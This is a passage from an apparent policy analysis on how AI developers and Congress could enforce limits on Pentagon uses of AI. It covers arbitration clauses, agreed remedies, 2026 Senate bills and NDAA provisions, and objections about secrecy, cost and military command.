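Because the parties to an OT write their own dispute terms, they could agree on a remedy in advance. The agreement could name an arbitrator with a security clearance and give that person 30 days to decide whether a use broke the contract. Federal agencies can accept binding arbitration, but only after issuing guidance on it in consultation with the attorney general.

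The agreement could also set a sum for each breach, so the developer would not have to prove a financial loss. Courts enforce such sums if they are a reasonable estimate of harm, but not if they are a punishment. A large sum would be hard to justify here because the developer's loss may be close to zero. A modest sum that covered the cost of investigating the breach would be easier to defend.

Suspension would be more useful than money, but NSPM-11 forbids disabling systems that troops depend on. A qualification about the government's "knowledge and approval" follows the list of forbidden powers. It may apply only to modifying the system, or it may apply to every power on the list, in which case the Pentagon could approve a power to suspend.

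The parties could avoid this problem by letting the Pentagon control access, so that no company had the power to disable anything. If the arbitrator found a breach, the Pentagon would have to block the office's account within a day. The developer would have to trust the Pentagon to obey, but if the Pentagon refused, it would be defying a named arbitrator instead of rejecting a supplier's opinion.

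The table adds these repairs, one after another, to the disputed search on the integrator's classified system. The values are again illustrative.

| Repair added | Change in one factor | Chance of a consequence |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.03% |
| Defined terms | Wording from 0.3 to 0.8 | 0.08% |
| Protected logs and a cleared auditor | Knowledge from 0.05 to 0.5 | 0.8% |
| Automatic referral | Action from 0.2 to 0.6 | 2.4% |
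| Agreed remedies | Remedy from 0.1 to 0.5 | 12% |

The logs and auditor would raise the chance only to 0.3% without the other repairs. A developer with limited bargaining power should still ask for them first, because they bring the largest single improvement. They also help with the other steps, since a developer with a clear record is more likely to complain and an arbitrator is more likely to believe the developer.

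### What Congress could do

If Congress forbade a use, every contract for "any lawful use" would automatically exclude it. Unlike a contractual limit, a statutory one would still apply if the Pentagon changed suppliers, and developers could not compete by offering to drop it. Tillipman argues that contracts bind only those who sign them and lack the public deliberation and durability of statutes.

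A president can rescind a presidential memo at any time. NSPM-11 rescinded its predecessor, National Security Memorandum 25, in one sentence. NSPM-11's ban on surveillance covers only "unauthorized or unlawful" activities, and the memo gives nobody a right to enforce it in court. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) dismisses the memo's assurances about civil liberties as lip service.

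Several members of Congress, most of them Democrats, proposed statutory limits in 2026. Axios' *Dems drafting AI guardrails for autonomous weapons, domestic spying* (2026) reported in March that Senate Democrats wanted to put them in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence policy bill.

| Proposal | Main limits on the Pentagon | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI Guardrails Act, S. 4113 | Bans AI for nuclear launch, domestic mass surveillance, and autonomous killing without human authorisation | Introduced on 17 March and sent to the Armed Services Committee |
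| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act, S. 4656 | Bans AI for nuclear targeting and launch, most analysis of individual Americans, and most fully autonomous weapons | Introduced on 2 June and sent to the same committee |
| Senate NDAA, S. 4784 | Bans AI for nuclear launch decisions and sets rules for human judgment, testing and records | Approved by the committee on 10 June |
| House NDAA | Tells the Pentagon to update its own policy | Passed by the House |

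In *Slotkin Legislation Puts Common-sense Guardrails on DOD AI Use Around Lethal Force*, the Office of Senator Elissa Slotkin (2026) promises that humans will authorise lethal strikes under the AI Guardrails Act, which Slotkin sponsored. The bill's text seems softer. Responsible Statecraft quotes it as forbidding autonomous killing "without appropriate levels of human judgment", which is close to the phrase in the Pentagon's existing directive. A statute with that wording would stop the Pentagon from abandoning the standard but leave it wide discretion over what is "appropriate".

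Gillibrand's bill is more exact, but Defense One's *New bill aims to regulate military uses of AI* (2026) reports that no other lawmaker had signed on when she announced it, and that she planned to offer parts of it as amendments to the NDAA. The bill also has a gap in enforcement. Contractors would have to report theft of a model's weights within 72 hours, but the Pentagon would not have to tell a developer about a forbidden use. The bill gives developers no right to sue and sets no penalty for officials.

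The committee's NDAA was the more likely route. Slotkin told NOTUS, in *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*, that she expected its base text to include her limits, and she took this as a sign of bipartisan agreement. Liang reports that the Republican majority instead accepted text that largely follows a bill by the Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons. The accepted text would write the Pentagon's review of autonomous weapons into law, require a way for operators to intervene, and create a central record of failures and near misses. It is less specific about domestic surveillance than the other Democratic proposals, so it would do more for the red line on weapons than for the one on surveillance.

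The committee sent its bill to the full Senate by 18 votes to 9, according to Defense Daily's *SASC Approves $1.14 Trillion FY ‘27 NDAA With ‘Right to Repair’ Reform*. In mid-October, Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*, compared the version the House had passed with the Senate committee's version. The two chambers therefore still had to agree on a text. A week later, the Center for American Progress, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, was still urging Congress to include strong limits. The House version leaves more to the Pentagon, so a compromise could weaken the Senate's rules.

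A statute would mainly improve the wording of the restriction. The letter writers might still never learn about their files, and a court might still find that nobody had the right to sue. But a breach would be a violation of law, which inspectors general investigate and whistleblower laws clearly cover.

Congress could go further by copying the enforcement provisions of the Antideficiency Act, which bars unauthorised spending. Agencies must report violations to the president and Congress, and officials who knowingly violate the Act commit a crime. Prosecutors have rarely, if ever, used the criminal penalty, so the reporting duty is probably the more useful part to copy.

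### Secrecy, cost and military control

The strongest security objection is that a complete log of what officers ask an AI model would be extremely valuable to a foreign spy, and every auditor is another person who could leak it. Keeping the log on the government's own network and releasing only the auditor's findings would reduce this risk, but not remove it. A developer whose contract depends on government policy may also not be allowed to read all of that policy, because NSPM-11 calls for a classified annex on sensitive issues.

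Cost is a smaller problem than it was for CMMC, which would have required assessments of about 80,000 companies, because only a few developers supply the leading models. If ten cleared auditors cost $300,000 each per year, they would cost $3 million in total, or 3% of the yearly value of a two-year, $200 million agreement. But on an agreement with only about $2 million committed, like OpenAI's first, the audit would cost more than the model. One team would therefore have to cover many contracts, and the government would probably have to pay for it. The Senate committee's bill would similarly create grants to help small companies pay for CMMC cybersecurity certification.

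The objection about military control is hardest to answer when the developer can shut the system off. The White House describes trust in the military as "rooted in an unbroken chain of command and accountability", and a company is outside that chain. An audit after an operation does not interrupt it, and Congress has authority over the armed forces that no supplier has. Limits on AI autonomy can even support military command. NOTUS reports that Vice President JD Vance told graduating Air Force cadets to be "jealous and selfish" about their role as decision makers in warfare.

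Statutory limits could still hamper the military. A defender of Gillibrand's bill wrote in Responsible Statecraft that suggesting the bill would prohibit military use of AI is "misleading", which is fair for most uses. The Pentagon could use AI to support lethal targeting and cyber operations after testing and a senior official's written approval. But a fully autonomous weapon outside the bill's exceptions would need a joint resolution of Congress naming the system. Even under the bill's accelerated procedure, the resolution could take 50 days to leave the Senate committee, a long delay if an enemy is jamming the radio links operators use to control their weapons.
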